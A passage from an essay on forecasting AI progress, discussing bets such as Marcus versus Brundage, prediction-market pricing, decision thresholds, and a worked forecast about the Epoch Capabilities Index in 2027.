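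Finally, people treat a lack of proof for a claim as proof that the claim is false. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously only when someone can show him AI doing those things now. That rule is good for judging a product demonstration, but it doesn't work for decisions about the future, where nobody can show anything yet. DeBoer's own wager is about the next three years. Some optimists make the opposite mistake and argue that no limit is near because nobody has proved that one is.

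Finding nothing is informative only if the search would probably have found something had it been there. If the alarm program that detects 90% of stalls raises no alarm, the probability of a stall can fall from 15% to 3%. With a weaker program that detects 10% of stalls and has a 5% false alarm rate, it would fall only to 14%.

### Bets and prediction markets

A bet requires two people to agree on what would settle their dispute. In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

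At those stakes, Brundage needs a chance of winning above 91% (20,000/22,000) to come out ahead on average, while Marcus needs only 9%. The odds therefore suggest that Brundage was very confident, but readers can learn almost nothing from them about Marcus's beliefs, and the two men warn against trying. They also pledged to donate the same amounts whoever wins, so they are mainly risking their reputations, and the result otherwise decides only who chooses the charities.

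Six of the tasks require the abilities of an ordinary adult or a professional, such as following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert. The other four are to write Pulitzer-level books, write Oscar-level screenplays, make Nobel-level discoveries, and turn arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Even if AI manages all six easier tasks, Brundage needs two of the four harder ones.

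Marcus counted at most four tasks done by the end of 2025, and possibly none. The two men had not settled the bet by June 2026, and it still has a year to run. Brundage's chances have probably improved since 2025. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that translating and checking OpenAI's long fluid-flow proof took 17 hours in September. The bet requires this for 20 out of 20 papers from different fields, so one proof doesn't complete the task, but the task no longer looks far off. If mathematicians confirm the fluid-flow result, Brundage could also argue that it is a Nobel-level discovery. He would still need all six easier tasks, and "reliably" and "bug-free" are strict requirements. The judges, whom both men must accept, have broad discretion and may take months to decide.

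A forecasting site can add the views of people with no stake in the argument. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, which left Brundage far below the 91% he needed. The same forecasters expected plenty of progress and gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of Marcus's tasks before 2030. But only 54 people had forecast the bet, and the 83% figure is nearly two years old, so it is a poor guide to the odds in December 2026.

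In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) define a crash by the revenue of three prominent companies. Remmelt pays Marcus $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026 and receives $25,000 if there is, so he breaks even if the chance of a crash is 5/30, or 17%. Remmelt put that chance at about 25% and Marcus put it at 4%, so by their own estimates both expected to profit, Remmelt by $2,500 and Marcus by $3,800. Any break-even point between 4% and 25% would have given both an expected profit, so the terms of a bet shouldn't be read as anyone's probability. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to one in eight, at which he would no longer want the bet.

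Prediction markets pay people for correcting a bad price, so they are usually better than one commentator's impression. But when a question won't be settled for years, the price can differ from the probability. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a contract that is 97% likely to pay $1 in two years is worth only about 88 cents today, and treating that price as a probability would give an estimate nine points too low. Trading also doesn't make a vague question any clearer.

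### When a range is enough

Sometimes a range is as useful as a single probability. Suppose a data centre will earn its builder $1 billion if AI progress continues and lose $3 billion if it stalls. Building makes sense as long as the chance of a stall is below 25%. Every comparison class in the table gives a lower chance than that, so a builder whose estimate is "somewhere between 5% and 22%" can already decide to build. But the disappointing launch in the worked case raised the chance to 26%, just above the threshold, so a builder who can wait two months for the next score should do so.

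*Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* similarly argues that the exact date of human-level AI matters little for most decisions, but that a large change in the chance of upheaval within a few years matters a lot.

Precise probabilities can be useful even when they are unstable. Redwood Research gives figures such as 26% while admitting that they shift from week to week. Greenblatt defends this precision by saying he would forecast slightly worse if he had to round to the nearest 5% or 10%. That is plausible, but readers could mistake the second digit for a sign of confidence.

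"I don't know" is the best answer when nobody has defined a stall, or when the date is very distant. If the yearly chance of a stall is 5%, the chance of at least one before 2040 is about 49%. If it is 22%, the chance is 96%. Nobody can say which yearly figure is closer to the truth, and a forecast of 70% would hide that uncertainty. Someone who has to act now still needs an estimate, because building the data centre amounts to betting that the chance of a stall is below 25%.

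### A forecast written out in full

Readers should be able to check a published forecast without asking the author anything. Many forecasts come close. In his September 2026 essay on self-improving AI, Naam argues that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He shows his data, writes "I could be wrong" and says what better data would help. But he gives no probability, and his conclusion that no explosion is coming "anytime soon" has no date. Marcus's prediction that human-level AI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027 has dates but no probability.

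A percentage can describe progress rather than probability. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on human-level AI, he was estimating how far along OpenAI was. R&D World shortened this to "70% to AGI" in a headline, which a hurried reader could mistake for the odds of achieving it.

It also helps to sort a forecast's grounds into measurements, arguments and guesses, because a plausible argument can make a forecast less accurate. In the AI Digest survey, many people reasoned that companies would avoid reporting high scores on a cybersecurity test. Epoch AI thinks this reasoning is partly why the median forecast was 20 points too low.

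The forecast below follows these rules. Its probabilities are one reasonable reading of the evidence, and other people could defend different ones.

> **Claim:** The best public score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) will rise by less than 2 points in 2027.
>
> **Probability:** 4%, with a 15% chance of a slowdown (a rise of less than 7 points).
>
> **Published:** 15 December 2026.
>
> **Measured:** The best score has recently risen by about 14 points a year. METR's time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months in its latest update, though on revised tasks.
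>
> **Argued:** Cheaper chips and better algorithms would keep some progress going even if budgets stopped growing. METR saw no technical bottleneck at Anthropic for the next year, but outsiders can't check most of its evidence. Training costs are also rising quickly, and the recent gains from reinforcement learning may not last.
>
> **Guessed:** The starting point is 10%, from comparison classes that give 5% to 22%. The recent evidence seems about three times as likely without a stall as with one, which lowers 10% to 4%. Nobody has measured that factor of three, and the 15% for a slowdown is a judgement.
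>
> **Resolution:** The rise is the difference between the score of the best model available to outside customers by 1 January 2027 and that of the best available by 1 January 2028, using the ECI edition public on 1 March 2028. If Epoch AI rescales the index, the thresholds change in proportion to the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The forecast is void if the index disappears, or if the developer of any of the three best models at the start of 2027 pauses its top training runs or holds back a finished model on safety grounds for more than 60 days in total that year.
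>
> **What would change it:** If there is no new record by 30 April 2027, the 4% would rise to about 21%, because that outcome is roughly 90% likely in a stall and 14% likely otherwise. A record at least 2 points above the starting score would almost certainly make the claim false.
>
> **Review date:** 1 May 2027.

Here is the same view as people usually publish it:

> AI progress isn't about to stall. The doubters have been wrong every time.

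If the ECI rises by only 1 point in 2027, the first author gets a Brier penalty of 0.92, and readers can check which of the stated reasons was wrong. The second author can still claim to have been right by saying that chatbots kept getting more useful, or that "about to" meant the spring. If the index rises by 14 points, both will look right, but the first author will deserve little credit for the 4%, because almost any optimist would have given a similar figure. The 15% for a slowdown is more useful because informed people disagree about it.
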